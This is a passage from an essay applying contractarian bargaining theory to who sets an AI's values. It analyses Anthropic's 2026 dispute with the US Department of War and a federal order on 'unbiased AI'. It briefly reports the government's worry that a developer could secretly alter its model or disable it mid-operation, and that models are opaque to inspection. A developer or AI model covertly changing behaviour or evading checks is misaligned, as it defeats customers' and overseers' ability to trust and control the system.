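People who bind themselves early may regret it. In the 1990s Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares of national wealth, and most sold them almost at once for very little. Forethought suggests limiting how much of their future resources people can commit, perhaps to 10 percent, and cancelling deals that were clearly unwise when people made them. Short agreements are another safeguard. The 1959 Antarctic Treaty allowed for a review after 30 years, which helped countries sign without knowing what the continent was worth. But a developer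 that has pulled ahead could use these safeguards to escape a deal, either by arguing that it was unwise from the start or by waiting for the review.

### Trade and threats after the race

If the binding devices fail, people with different values might still bargain with the winner. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill are hopeful about such trades when people want different things. One group might want a comfortable, familiar society in our galaxy, while another wants as much happiness as possible anywhere. The first could take the Milky Way and the second the other galaxies, and each would get nearly everything it wanted. Two groups that want to use the same resources to worship different gods would gain much less from trading.

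Threats could undo these gains. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine Alice, who does not care about animals, threatening to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob, who does care, gives her what she wants. Bob may lose whether he gives in or refuses. People with scruples are also less likely to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to people without scruples.

The no-agreement point can reward such people even when they are not bluffing. Arbital describes an objection by Thomas Cederborg to bargaining from a baseline where one randomly chosen person would become dictator. Suppose 1 percent of people really want to create a hell for everyone else. If a good future is worth 1 to the rest of humanity and this hell is worth −100, their expected value is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, even if every other dictator would create a good future. They would do better to give the 1 percent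 all the resources in return for a promise not to hurt anyone. Yudkowsky agreed that this was enough reason to reject the baseline. Gauthier's proviso would also rule it out, but a developer would need a reason to accept the proviso.

Concentrated power makes trade less useful, because fewer values have anyone to bargain for them. Moorhouse and MacAskill also warn that a majority could ban things that only a minority values.

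### Why the number of power-holders matters

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* gives another argument for spreading power widely. A moral public good is something many people want for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming. Each person may care too little to pay for it alone, but they can all gain if everyone pays.

In its main example, a million people each own a galaxy, which they can fill with either simulations of themselves or flourishing civilisations that everyone values. Each person values a galaxy of their own simulations at 1,000 and any galaxy of flourishing at 1. Acting alone, everyone chooses simulations and gets 1,000. If they all agree to choose flourishing, each gets 1,000,000, because each values all million galaxies. With only 500 owners, the same agreement would give each person 500, so they would do better to keep their simulations.

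Each owner would most like to keep making simulations while the others pay for flourishing. Forethought therefore recommends combining widely shared power with a government that can tax people for the goods they vote for. It has doubts about voluntary contracts, since people might even alter themselves to stop caring about the good to avoid paying for it. The result also depends on what people want. Some may spend a fixed share of their wealth on shared goals regardless of how much good it does, and some shared goals could be bad.

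The thousandfold gain assumes an equal division, which a likely winner has little reason to accept. Someone who owned all million galaxies would get a billion points (1,000 × 1,000,000) from simulations, but only a million if they gave away all but one galaxy and everyone then funded flourishing. So anyone with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning everything would rather gamble than share equally, if they valued every point equally and there was no risk of conflict. The leading AI developers may well have better odds than that.

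Moorhouse and MacAskill advise against simply trying to gain power, even for people who do not expect others to come round to their values. They accept that there would be an argument for doing so if people's values never converged, which they think is more likely if anti-realism is true. They advise against it partly because one person can do more good in a world where values do converge, unless that person can increase their own power enormously. That exception matters little to most people, but it could apply to the founders of a leading AI company.

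## Applying the steps to two disputes with the US government

In February 2026 Anthropic refused a contract term that the US Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) wanted in all its AI contracts. The Department then excluded the company from its supply chain. The dispute was mainly about what the military could do with Claude, and less about the values Anthropic trains into it. It is still a useful test because both sides had alternatives, one side made threats, and two courts had to decide which threats the law allowed. An order President Donald Trump signed in July 2025 does concern trained values, but it caused much less open conflict.

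### The demand and the refusal

According to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for military customers allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI could choose and strike a target by itself.

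In autumn 2025 the Department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum requiring "any lawful use" language in every Department contract for AI services.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that many other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Department, the Department's partners or any other agency. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

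Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. It also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. It accepted that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, and it repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier.

The Department held that the law already limits what the military can do, and that a supplier should not add its own limits. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over military operations. Sean Parnell, a Pentagon spokesman, said in February that the Department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement (Fox News, *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer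 (2026) later defended the Department on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thought that a vendor creates dangerous uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses of a critical system.

### The designation and the two rulings

On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred anyone who did business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

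Hegseth formalized the designation on 3 March, under two laws. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the Department's risk assessment, emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, because Congress had assigned review under one of the laws to the federal appeals court in Washington. In San Francisco, District Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the law in her case covers sabotage by an adversary, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. By then the government had stopped defending its original claim that Anthropic could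 alter Claude or shut it off during an operation.

On 25 September, the Washington court reached the opposite result under the other law, by two votes to one. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Department had ample support for seeing a risk. Restrictions Anthropic had trained into Claude had already stopped it from performing some tasks for government users. A disagreement over an operation abroad had also left the Department unsure whether Claude would work when needed, although Lin had noted that Amodei told the Department he had no objection to that use. This law, passed in 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product so that it fails to function. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the definition "turns on what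 Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was aimed at deception and subversion and did not cover restrictions a contractor enforces openly.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request (Law360, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in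 *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. The exclusion under the 2018 law stands in the meantime.

### What each side could do without a deal

The Department and Anthropic could manage without each other, though each would lose something. The Department had other suppliers, although it needed up to 180 days to remove Claude from its systems. Anthropic had other customers, and how much it stood to lose depended on which response the government chose.

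| If Anthropic refuses | What Anthropic loses | What the courts decided |
|---|---|---|
| The Department buys from someone else | An agreement worth up to $200 million over two years | Lin said the Department was free to do this |
| The Department also bars its contractors from using Claude in their work for it | Military sales through other companies | Lawful under the 2018 law, unlawful under the narrower one |
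| Every agency stops using Claude, and military contractors must cut all ties with Anthropic | Billions of dollars in 2026, by the company's estimate | Unlawful, according to Lin |
| The government compels Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions | Control over the terms | No ruling, because the government did not try it |

The choice of row can change whether Anthropic does better to refuse or give in. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Anthropic values a contract with its two restrictions at 10, a contract without them at 6, and no contract at 8. If the Department merely buys elsewhere, Anthropic does better to refuse, since 8 is more than 6. If refusing brings all the punishments and leaves Anthropic with 2, it does better to give in.

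Anthropic refused anyway, possibly because it expected a court to undo the punishment. If the chance of that is *q*, and a victory restores the full 8, refusing is worth 8*q* + 2(1 − *q*), which is more than 6 when *q* is above two thirds. The no-agreement point therefore depends partly on the courts, and Lin suspended most of the measures within a month. Or Anthropic may have valued a contract without the restrictions at less than 2, in which case the threat could not have worked. The company told the court that dropping the restrictions would "erode the very purpose" for which its founders had created it, which is still a prudential reason to refuse.

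A threat also works only if the other side can avoid the punishment by giving in. Government lawyers told Lin that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model regardless of its contract, and she concluded that the company could not have avoided punishment just by accepting the terms. But the lawyers took that position months later. In February, Hegseth had presented acceptance as the way to avoid punishment, and Anthropic had to decide on that basis.

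Gauthier doubted that rational people would carry out threats when doing so would leave them worse off. The government carried out most of its threat against Anthropic, and gave up a product that Hegseth had just praised. Lin thought the aim was to make a public example of Anthropic to other AI companies and contractors. If so, carrying out the threat may have benefited the government overall. Suppose that the Department lost 4 units of value by punishing Anthropic, but that this persuaded each of three other developers to make concessions worth 2. The Department would come out 2 ahead. A government that buys from many developers can therefore have good reason to carry out threats that would be irrational in a single negotiation.

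### Declining to buy and punishing a refusal

Lin's distinction between choosing another vendor and punishing a critic resembles the Lockean proviso, which compares each party's position with what it would be if the other were absent. Without the Department, Anthropic would have no military contract, so the Department does not make it worse off by ceasing to buy. But Anthropic could still sell Claude to a company that makes army boots and wants help with its accounts, and Hegseth's order to contractors would have taken that customer away. The government conceded to Lin that no statute authorised Hegseth to do this.

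The line Lin drew and the proviso lead to different conclusions about Trump's order to federal agencies. The proviso allows an agency to stop using Claude, because the agency is only withdrawing its business. But Lin found the order unlawful because its purpose was to punish speech and it took away Anthropic's right to be considered for federal work. Her reasoning depends on the government's motive and on rights the company already had under US law. A contractarian who wants to derive rights from a bargain cannot assume those rights at the start, but a developer deciding what to do can rely on them as long as courts will enforce them.

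The appeals court treated the exclusion more like a buyer walking away from a deal. The majority held that the Department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a term the Department considered essential, and found no link between the exclusion and the company's advocacy. In its view, Hegseth could make "a clean break" and did not have to examine every contractor's use of Claude. The same judges had declined to suspend the exclusion in April, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing the military's supply of AI during a war.

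The two courts disagreed less than their results suggest. The appeals court was reviewing only the exclusion under the 2018 law, not the government-wide ban or the order to contractors, and it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. They did disagree about motive and about the exclusion's role in the bargaining. Lin treated it as a penalty on top of the loss of a contract, while the majority treated it as a way of ending the relationship. The law blog Notice & Comment pointed out that the Department could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement but chose a rarely used statute instead. That counts against the majority's description, although ordinary procurement might have taken longer to remove Claude from contractors' systems.

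Bot Mutiny quotes Henderson's warning that Anthropic's replacement must "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". If the majority's decision survives, other developers will start negotiating from the second row of the table and can expect worse terms even if nobody threatens them.

### Why they did not agree, and whether either side could trust the other

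If Parnell described the Department's intentions correctly, it wanted permission for two uses it did not plan. Both sides could apparently have gained from a contract that ruled out those uses. One obstacle was that Parnell had spoken only about what the Department wanted at the time. A later secretary might want something else, and Congress might change what was lawful. A written restriction would have protected Anthropic against both changes, but the Department would then have had to argue with a supplier about what the restriction meant, perhaps during an operation.

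Anthropic's offer to relax its own rule seems to have made this worse. Michael said in a declaration that, at a meeting in December, Anthropic's leaders had suggested the Department could call them in real time to request an exception. He described the offer as a demand for an approval role in military decisions.

Neither side could fully check what the other was doing. Anthropic could not see the military's prompts, and the Northern District of California ruling notes that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy. The Department could therefore have broken the terms without Anthropic finding out. The Department, in turn, could not inspect a new model's values directly. It and its cloud providers tested each version before approving it, and Lin saw no evidence that these tests were inadequate. Government lawyers replied that AI models are too large and "opaque" to evaluate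 like hardware, according to ABC News. Judge Neomi Rao, who joined Katsas's opinion, called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the oral argument, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

The D.C. Circuit majority described the constitution, the document of principles that Anthropic trains Claude to follow, as one of the ways the company restricts what its model will do. After the government dropped its claim about shutting Claude off remotely, it relied on the worry that Anthropic could change each new version before delivering it. Every developer can do that, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other model of this kind. A developer reading the decision could conclude that firm values in a model become a liability when a powerful customer dislikes them. It would then have a self-interested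 reason to train its model to hold the values that this customer wants, whether or not anyone else could accept them.

Competition also worked against the restrictions, because the Department could look for a supplier with fewer objections. If every leading developer had refused the same two uses, Hegseth could not have pointed to the other developers. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in support of Anthropic, so some people at its rivals might have welcomed a common position. OpenAI's deal may not have given the Department everything it had asked of Anthropic, since OpenAI and the Department reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", though Amodei dismissed this as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff.

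Anthropic's technical strength helped it. In April 2026, a month after the designation, it announced a new model, Mythos. White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on it, and news reports said the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to use it. A developer with a much better product can apparently keep a government interested even during a lawsuit between them. This leverage does not make the terms more impartial, because the developer could use it to defend any values it chose for its AI.

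### Who was absent

Officials and executives negotiated the terms, but the people with the most at stake were those the military might watch or kill. Americans had some indirect influence because they can vote, and because the American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology filed briefs supporting Anthropic. The company also bargained for Americans, as Bob did for his dog, although this did the company considerable harm.

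People in other countries had less protection. Anthropic's surveillance restriction covered only Americans, and its policy allowed some intelligence collection and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists briefs from former judges, investors, trade associations and theologians, but none from a foreign government or from a group set up to represent civilians abroad. A contractarian would expect this, since foreigners have little to offer or withhold. It isn't proof, because Anthropic may think that a government can legitimately spy on foreigners but not on its own citizens.

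The restriction on autonomous weapons would protect people anywhere. But Anthropic based it largely on Claude's unreliability, so the protection could disappear once models make fewer mistakes.

### The order on "unbiased" AI

Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* on 23 July 2025. He told federal agencies to buy only language models that developers had built according to two "Unbiased AI Principles":

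1. Truth-seeking. A model should answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy and scientific inquiry first, and acknowledge uncertainty.
2. Ideological neutrality. A model should be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. Developers must not deliberately build partisan judgments into its answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see them.

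A developer that loses a contract for breaking these terms has to pay for removing its model. Trump allowed exceptions for national security systems and left the private market alone.

The White House budget office issued detailed guidance in December 2025 and gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. A developer can show compliance mainly by handing over documents, such as its usage policy and a description of the model, and by giving users a way to report bad answers. It does not normally have to reveal the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. After the March deadline, the burden on a developer depends largely on how each agency writes and enforces its contracts.

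The large developers kept selling to the government. In August 2025, a month after the order, Anthropic agreed to supply Claude to all three branches. In October and November, OpenAI and Anthropic each published tests of political bias in their own models. Anthropic's test gave a model paired requests from opposite political sides and compared the answers.

The evidence that the government's buying power led to these tests is weak. Anthropic did not mention Trump's order when it announced its test, and OpenAI had told its models to default to objectivity five months before he signed it. If developers already wanted to look neutral, they gave up little by agreeing. The order also did not make their models neutral. Claude still often gave only left-leaning answers in the Washington Post test described earlier. The Post may not have tested the versions that agencies use, but a developer that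 satisfies the government with documents has no strong reason to change those versions or the ones the Post tested.

The second principle is close to the opt-in setting discussed earlier. As written, it is a demand from a powerful buyer that people on both sides of a dispute could accept. But the buyer also decides what counts as bias. The only dogma Trump named is one his opponents are more likely to hold, and they had no part in drafting the order. A later president could keep the same two principles and name a different dogma. The principles would move models towards neutrality between views if an agency enforced them evenly, but checking only for DEI would replace one slant with another.

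Trump's order mostly uses the government's freedom not to buy, which is permissible under Lin's distinction. The order therefore has less force than the threats against Anthropic, since a developer can refuse and keep its other customers. It is also more acceptable as a bargain, because a developer that agrees is probably better off than if the government had never been a customer.

### Evidence about impartial terms

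These disputes show that a developer's need for cooperation does not always push it towards impartial settings. The Department wanted fewer limits on its own use of AI, and it could impose heavy losses on Anthropic for refusing. Neither side sought terms that everyone affected could accept. The military's use of Claude will reflect the company's views on war and privacy if Anthropic wins, and the government's views if it loses. The 2025 order comes closer to supporting the contractarian argument, but only if agencies apply it to both political sides.

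The two cases cannot show how often bargaining has either result. In both, the developer faced the US government, which can buy but can also ban, prosecute and compel. Customers, staff and the public lack those legal powers. They might push harder for fairness or not push at all. Disputes that reach a court are also unusual. If another developer had quietly accepted "any lawful use" in January, or quietly persuaded the Department to exclude the same two uses, there would be no ruling to study.

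Changes in a developer's bargaining position would provide better evidence. Researchers could test the models a company sells to agencies and to the public with the same politically opposed requests, before and after the company wins a large federal contract. If both versions became more balanced, the government's leverage would have helped everyone. If only the agencies' version changed, or if both moved towards the views of whoever held office, the company would have been giving its strongest customer what it wanted.

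## What a moral anti-realist can take from the argument

When a critic called the founders' assistant unfair for its slant on abortion, they replied that no fact made the critic's attitude better than theirs. Suppose an adviser tells them they have a reason to drop the slant, because it will lose them users and may provoke a regulator. They could give the adviser the same reply, but whether it works depends on if their anti-realism denies only moral facts or all facts about what people have reason to do.

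### Whether prudential reasons survive

Some anti-realists deny only moral facts. They can argue that a prudential reason applies to someone only because of what that person wants, while a moral duty would have to apply regardless. In *The scope of instrumental morality*, Moehler (2013) states prudential reasoning as a conditional: if an agent believes that an action is the best means to an end, and still aims at that end after weighing the costs and benefits, then the agent should take that action. The conditional doesn't specify which ends an agent should have.

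The word "should" causes the difficulty. Suppose a founder wants more users, knows that his AI's slant drives them away, and keeps it anyway. The adviser calls this irrational, and he answers that he doesn't care about being rational. If she insists that he should still take the means to his ends, she is stating a rule that applies to him whatever he wants, which is the same feature that made moral duties suspect to the anti-realist.

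Her best reply is that he already uses this standard whenever he sets a budget or hires an engineer. Robert Nozick argued that instrumental rationality is common to all theories of rationality, so everyone can take it for granted. The economist Lionel Robbins called rejecting it a "revolt against life itself". A founder who makes plans has little reason to dismiss advice about how to carry them out, although neither remark proves that there are facts about what people should do.

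This defence works better for a developer's present aims than for its future interests. Suppose a slant gains the developer 10 this year and loses it 3 in each of the next five years. A founder who cares equally about all six years loses 5 overall. A founder who plans to sell the company in two years, and does not care what happens after that, gains 4. The adviser could call the second founder mistaken only by saying that later losses count whether or not he cares about them, which sounds like another duty. The insurance argument and Hobbes's answer to the Foole both work only for a developer that already takes a long view.

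Other anti-realists deny that there are any facts about what anyone has reason to do, even out of self-interest. They can still accept the facts the adviser cites, such as how many users would leave and what a regulator could do. For them, the bargaining argument becomes a prediction that a developer with certain aims and accurate beliefs will tend to offer terms that powerful people accept.

A prediction can guide the founders. If they want to keep their users, learning that a million are about to leave will probably change their minds, and adding "so you ought to act" contributes little. They can also recognise a factual mistake, such as having believed that only a thousand users would leave. But they can't say that a founder who knew the facts and acted against his own aims did anything wrong.

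A prediction is also easier to refute. In one of the bargaining experiments described earlier, players often took a payment and left when both sides could have done better by sharing. The theory was wrong about those players if it is used to predict behavior, but someone who uses it to say what is rational can reply that the players made a mistake.

The founders' grounds for rejecting morality matter too. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) describes a person who believes that baobab trees are native to Australia and then learns that a pill gave her this belief. The belief might still be true, but she has lost her justification for it. In evolutionary debunking arguments, natural selection plays the role of the pill. Richard Joyce, for example, argued that our moral beliefs come from a capacity that evolved to foster cooperation, so we can explain them without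 supposing that there are moral truths.

Founders who find this persuasive may face a similar challenge to their self-interest, because evolution also explains why animals look after themselves. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argued that evolutionary considerations undermine egoistic values but not impartial concern for everyone. If they are right, the belief that one's own interests have special importance may be harder to defend than the belief that everyone's interests matter. The founders can answer that they hold no such belief about their own interests, and that having aims is enough to give them a reason to bargain.

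Given that answer, the founders can say that bargaining serves their aims, but not that they have discovered it to be the correct way to choose an AI's values. The reason, as Dale and Saad point out, is that a debunking argument against all our values also applies to our judgments about which criterion to fall back on when making that choice.

### Whether the starting point is free of morality

An argument that starts from the founders' aims could still rely on a moral assumption later. Moehler thinks Gauthier's does, because it depends on constrained maximization. The orthodox theory of rational choice allows only straightforward maximizers, so Moehler agrees with the philosopher Gerald Gaus that theories like Gauthier's change the concept of rationality. Gauthier also cannot rely on Nozick's point, because not every theory of rationality tells people to keep agreements at a loss.

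The charge that Gauthier has changed the subject seems stronger than the charge that he has moralized it. Moehler's later article, *Contractarianism: Morality, Rationality, and the Context of Choice* (2023), gives the ban on contradicting oneself as an example of a non-moral norm. Gauthier could say the same of a norm that tells people to act on dispositions that benefit them. He would find it harder to say this of the requirement that constrained maximizers keep only nearly fair agreements, since the founders may ask why fairness should matter to them.

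Moehler's own theory does not rely on constrained maximization. People first rely on whatever moral ideals they share. If these fail to settle a dispute and violence threatens, they may still share the goal of living in peace. That goal is enough to support his rule, which meets everyone's basic needs first and divides the rest according to bargaining power. He assumes that people are roughly equal in their ability to harm one another, so nobody can count on being the stronger party in every future conflict. Someone left without the means to survive would go back to fighting, so he argues that prudent people would choose a rule that prevents this.

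Messina and Wiens (2020), in *Morals From Rationality Alone*, reply that even this modest theory needs more than instrumental rationality. In their formal model, two people repeatedly choose a rule for dividing resources and fight if they choose different rules. They reconstruct a valid argument for Moehler's rule, but only by adding assumptions that go beyond the standard account of rationality.

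The earlier game of written demands suggests why rationality might not be enough. Each side could work out how to answer the demand it expected, but it couldn't work out which demand to expect.

Moehler answered in 2023 that he had never tried to derive morality from rationality alone. He accepts that the orthodox theory of rational choice supports several bargaining rules and that further assumptions are needed to choose between them. He takes his from Hobbes's picture of human life and says they are not moral assumptions. He also complains that the model neglects people who fall below subsistence and may drop out of society altogether.

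An anti-realist can accept all of this, but the founders still have to check whether the theory's assumptions fit them. The theory assumes that the parties are roughly equal, so it doesn't fit a developer that expects its AI to win every dispute. It also leaves out people who would rather fight than give up their favourite moral principle. Founders who would accept a ruinous court battle to keep their assistant arguing about abortion closely resemble those people.

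The argument may depend heavily on other people's morality, even if the developer's own reasoning contains none. Gaus argues that people are "rule-following punishers", who come to value their society's moral rules partly for the rules' own sake and will punish those who break them even when doing so leaves them worse off. He thinks that people could not have become like this by reasoning from self-interest, but that social and cultural evolution could have made them so.

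Suppose a user gets 3 units of value from a slanted assistant and would get 2 from a neutral rival. She stays if she cares only about her own convenience, but leaves if punishing unfairness is worth another 2 to her. Users who value punishing unfairness make a boycott far more credible, because they are less tempted to leave the boycotting to others. Much of an anti-realist developer's self-interested reason to make its assistant impartial may therefore depend on customers who believe in right and wrong.

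### Terms that nobody agreed to

Gauthier also asks people to follow terms they would have agreed to in a bargain that never took place, so Dworkin's objection to hypothetical agreements applies fully. Suppose the public won 32 points in real bargaining but would have won 50 in Gauthier's ideal bargain. The developer could ask why it should hand over the other 18.

Gauthier's case for keeping agreements doesn't answer this. At most, it supports acting on a disposition that a person actually acquired because acquiring it was in their interest. The ideal bargain needs something broader, and Principle P is one attempt to supply it. Under this principle, if it would be rational in some situation to become disposed to do something, then it is rational to do that thing when the occasion arises, even for someone who was never in that situation.

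Principle P requires absurd behaviour. Suppose a rich eccentric offers you $10 million to press a button that will dispose you, for the next four hours, to pull out a handful of your own hair whenever you hear someone shout "Eureka!" Pressing the button is rational. If you press it and your roommate then solves a puzzle and shouts the word, it is already doubtful that pulling out your hair is rational, since you have the money. But Principle P requires you to pull out your hair even if you turned the offer down, because accepting would have been rational. It also requires this of people who never met the eccentric, since somebody could have made them such an offer.

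The same reasoning would justify almost any conclusion about what values an AI should have. A developer close to bankruptcy might have agreed to let a public panel write its AI's answers in return for a rescue, so by Principle P every developer should do so. A public desperate for a medical breakthrough might have agreed to let the developer's founders slant every answer, so every developer should allow that too. Gauthier needs to explain why his imagined bargain should bind developers when these two should not.

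Gauthier replied in 2013 that people cannot actually conduct the ideal bargain, and that following its terms brings society as near as possible to a voluntary association. Many people will find this attractive, but founders need not want to live in a voluntary association, or may want it less than they want to win an argument about abortion. Gauthier seems to be appealing to a liberal ideal and no longer to self-interest alone.

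An anti-realist can still use hypothetical agreement more modestly, as a forecast. If the developer and the public would probably settle on an even split after a year of lobbying that left each side 5 points worse off, both gain by going straight to that split. The developer needs good grounds for thinking that the public would actually hold out for those terms, but it doesn't have to believe that the imagined agreement binds it. It won't have such grounds in the case of people who can't hold out for anything.

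### Wronging someone as a mistake about oneself

The philosopher Nicholas Southwood objected that contractarians misdescribe what is bad about wronging someone. According to a review of his 2010 book *Contractualism and the Foundations of Morality* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he expects a moral theory to explain morality's authority and its concern for other people. He also expects the theory to be impartial while leaving people room for their own projects. He thinks Hobbesian theories fail this test, and Bocchiola (2015) quotes him as saying they give an "implausibly personal and partial characterization of the moral point of view".

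Suppose an assistant writes contemptuously about a minority, an employer who reads its answers turns away a qualified woman, and the developer loses customers when the story comes out. On a contractarian account, the developer misjudged its own interests, and an honest apology would express regret for underestimating how many subscribers would notice. The harm to the woman matters because it led other people to withdraw their business.

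The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on contractarianism calls this the normativity objection. A developer that accepted the theory would have no reason to feel guilt, only annoyance with itself for acting irrationally. Guilt might lead the developer to find the woman and compensate her, while annoyance might lead it to hide its slants better.

The same entry offers two replies. The first is that Gauthier's bargaining rule and the proviso already take other people's concerns into account. This is true of the terms they produce, but not of the founders' motive for accepting them. The second is that Kantians face a version of the same problem, because they also base morality on a feature of the agent, its autonomous reason.

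Gauthier gives a more interesting reply in the last chapter of *Morals by agreement*, where he describes the "liberal individual". He suggests that people who cooperate on good terms come to care about each other, especially in activities that nobody can do alone, such as playing in an orchestra. Self-interest starts the relationship, and affection can follow once the relationship is secure. An engineer who spends a year working with blind users because the company wants their subscriptions may end up caring whether the product serves them well.

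This claim about human psychology seems realistic, but it might fail for a particular founder. It also concerns people who already cooperate with each other, so it does little for a job applicant whom the engineer never meets. A company can dismiss the engineer and still keep the subscribers.

An anti-realist should not press Southwood's objection too hard, because critics want a reason that anti-realists may be unable to provide, one that is about the woman and also applies to founders who care nothing for her. If reasons depend on what people care about, a reason for those founders has to be based on something else they care about, such as money. Gauthier's theory still allows founders who do care about the woman to act for her sake. Part of the apparent defect in his theory is therefore a consequence of basing reasons on aims.

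The rest of the objection stands. A developer that behaves well only because this serves its interests will look for chances to do less, or to mislead people about its motives, whenever this doesn't hurt its prospects. Anita Superson makes the related point that Gauthier answers people who ask why they should act morally, but not people who think acting morally is enough, whatever their motive. The public could perhaps live with a developer that takes the latter view, as long as somebody checks its answers.

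### Concern and commitment

Anti-realists can also favor impartial settings for other reasons, the simplest being that they care about the people the settings affect. They can have this concern without a moral fact that makes it correct, just as the founders can want more users without one.

The test for including a group, *b* + *h* > *c*, can allow for such concern. Let *g* be what the group gains from an acceptable setting and *k* the weight that the founders give to its interests compared with their own. They should include the group if

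*b* + *h* + *kg* > *c*

In the earlier example, free users brought the developer 4, could do 3 of damage, and required a setting that would cost it 5. Suppose the setting is worth 40 to the users, and the founders give the users' interests a fifth of the weight of their own. Concern then adds 8 to the left side. If the users lose all their leverage, *b* and *h* fall to zero, but the remaining 8 still exceeds 5. If the weight were zero, only leverage could protect the users. If it were a tenth, concern would add only 4, and the founders would still drop them once they became powerless.

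Concern does not always lead to neutrality, however. Founders who think that abortion harms women, or that banning it does, may slant their assistant because they care about its users, and may slant it more the more they care. At best, such concern supports giving each person equal weight, but it leaves the founders free to decide what is good for everyone.

A contractualist commitment avoids that problem better. The founders could commit to using only settings that they can justify to each person affected, including people who reject their views. Dale and Saad's list of possible targets for an AI's values includes acting in ways that no one can reasonably reject. They note that such standards are hard to formalize and measure, whereas social scientists have established methods for measuring people's preferences.

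An anti-realist can adopt this policy as a choice about how to live with other people, without thinking that it matches any independent fact. The founders might explain that they want relations in which each side can defend its conduct to the other. That is a reason for anyone who wants such relations, whether or not the other side can retaliate.

Southwood tried to find a contractualist standard that people cannot so easily decline. In his view, moral rules are the common code that people would agree to live by if they deliberated perfectly. Perfect deliberators are sincere, share information, listen, try to persuade one another, and check their own commitments for inconsistency. He argues that anyone who deliberates with others already accepts these norms. If he is right, founders who publish their model's rules and invite comments on them have already accepted these norms, perhaps without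 realising it.

The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews doubts that this binds everyone. People also think of themselves as spouses, citizens or members of a profession, and they may reasonably rank one of these roles above their role as deliberators. A founder could put his religion or his company first. The reviewer adds that even sincere deliberators may never agree on a single code, since reasonable people weigh values differently, as they do on abortion. A developer that followed Southwood might therefore still have to choose between several codes.

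Concern and commitment don't weaken when the people affected lose their power. This is their great advantage over bargaining, which gives a self-interested developer no reason to protect people who have no leverage and no one to use it on their behalf. But neither can motivate a founder who lacks it, and telling him he ought to care won't help if he has already rejected every "ought" of that kind. Bargaining can still appeal to his other aims, and to those of his successors, since a new owner who doesn't share the founders' concern for a minority will still take a threatened boycott into account.

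### What a moral realist can use

The bargaining argument does not require anti-realism. A founder who believes that abortion is wrong as a matter of fact still needs customers, staff and permits, and people who disagree with her can withhold their business, labor or approval. Her belief also gives her a reason to slant the assistant toward her view, which may outweigh the commercial loss if she is certain enough. An anti-realist who opposes abortion just as strongly might make the same choice.

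Bargaining may even be most useful between moral realists. If two founders each think the other is blind to a moral truth about abortion, they can't agree on neutral assistants by working out who is right. They can still agree without conceding anything about abortion, because both can see that neutrality is better for them than a contest between slanted assistants.

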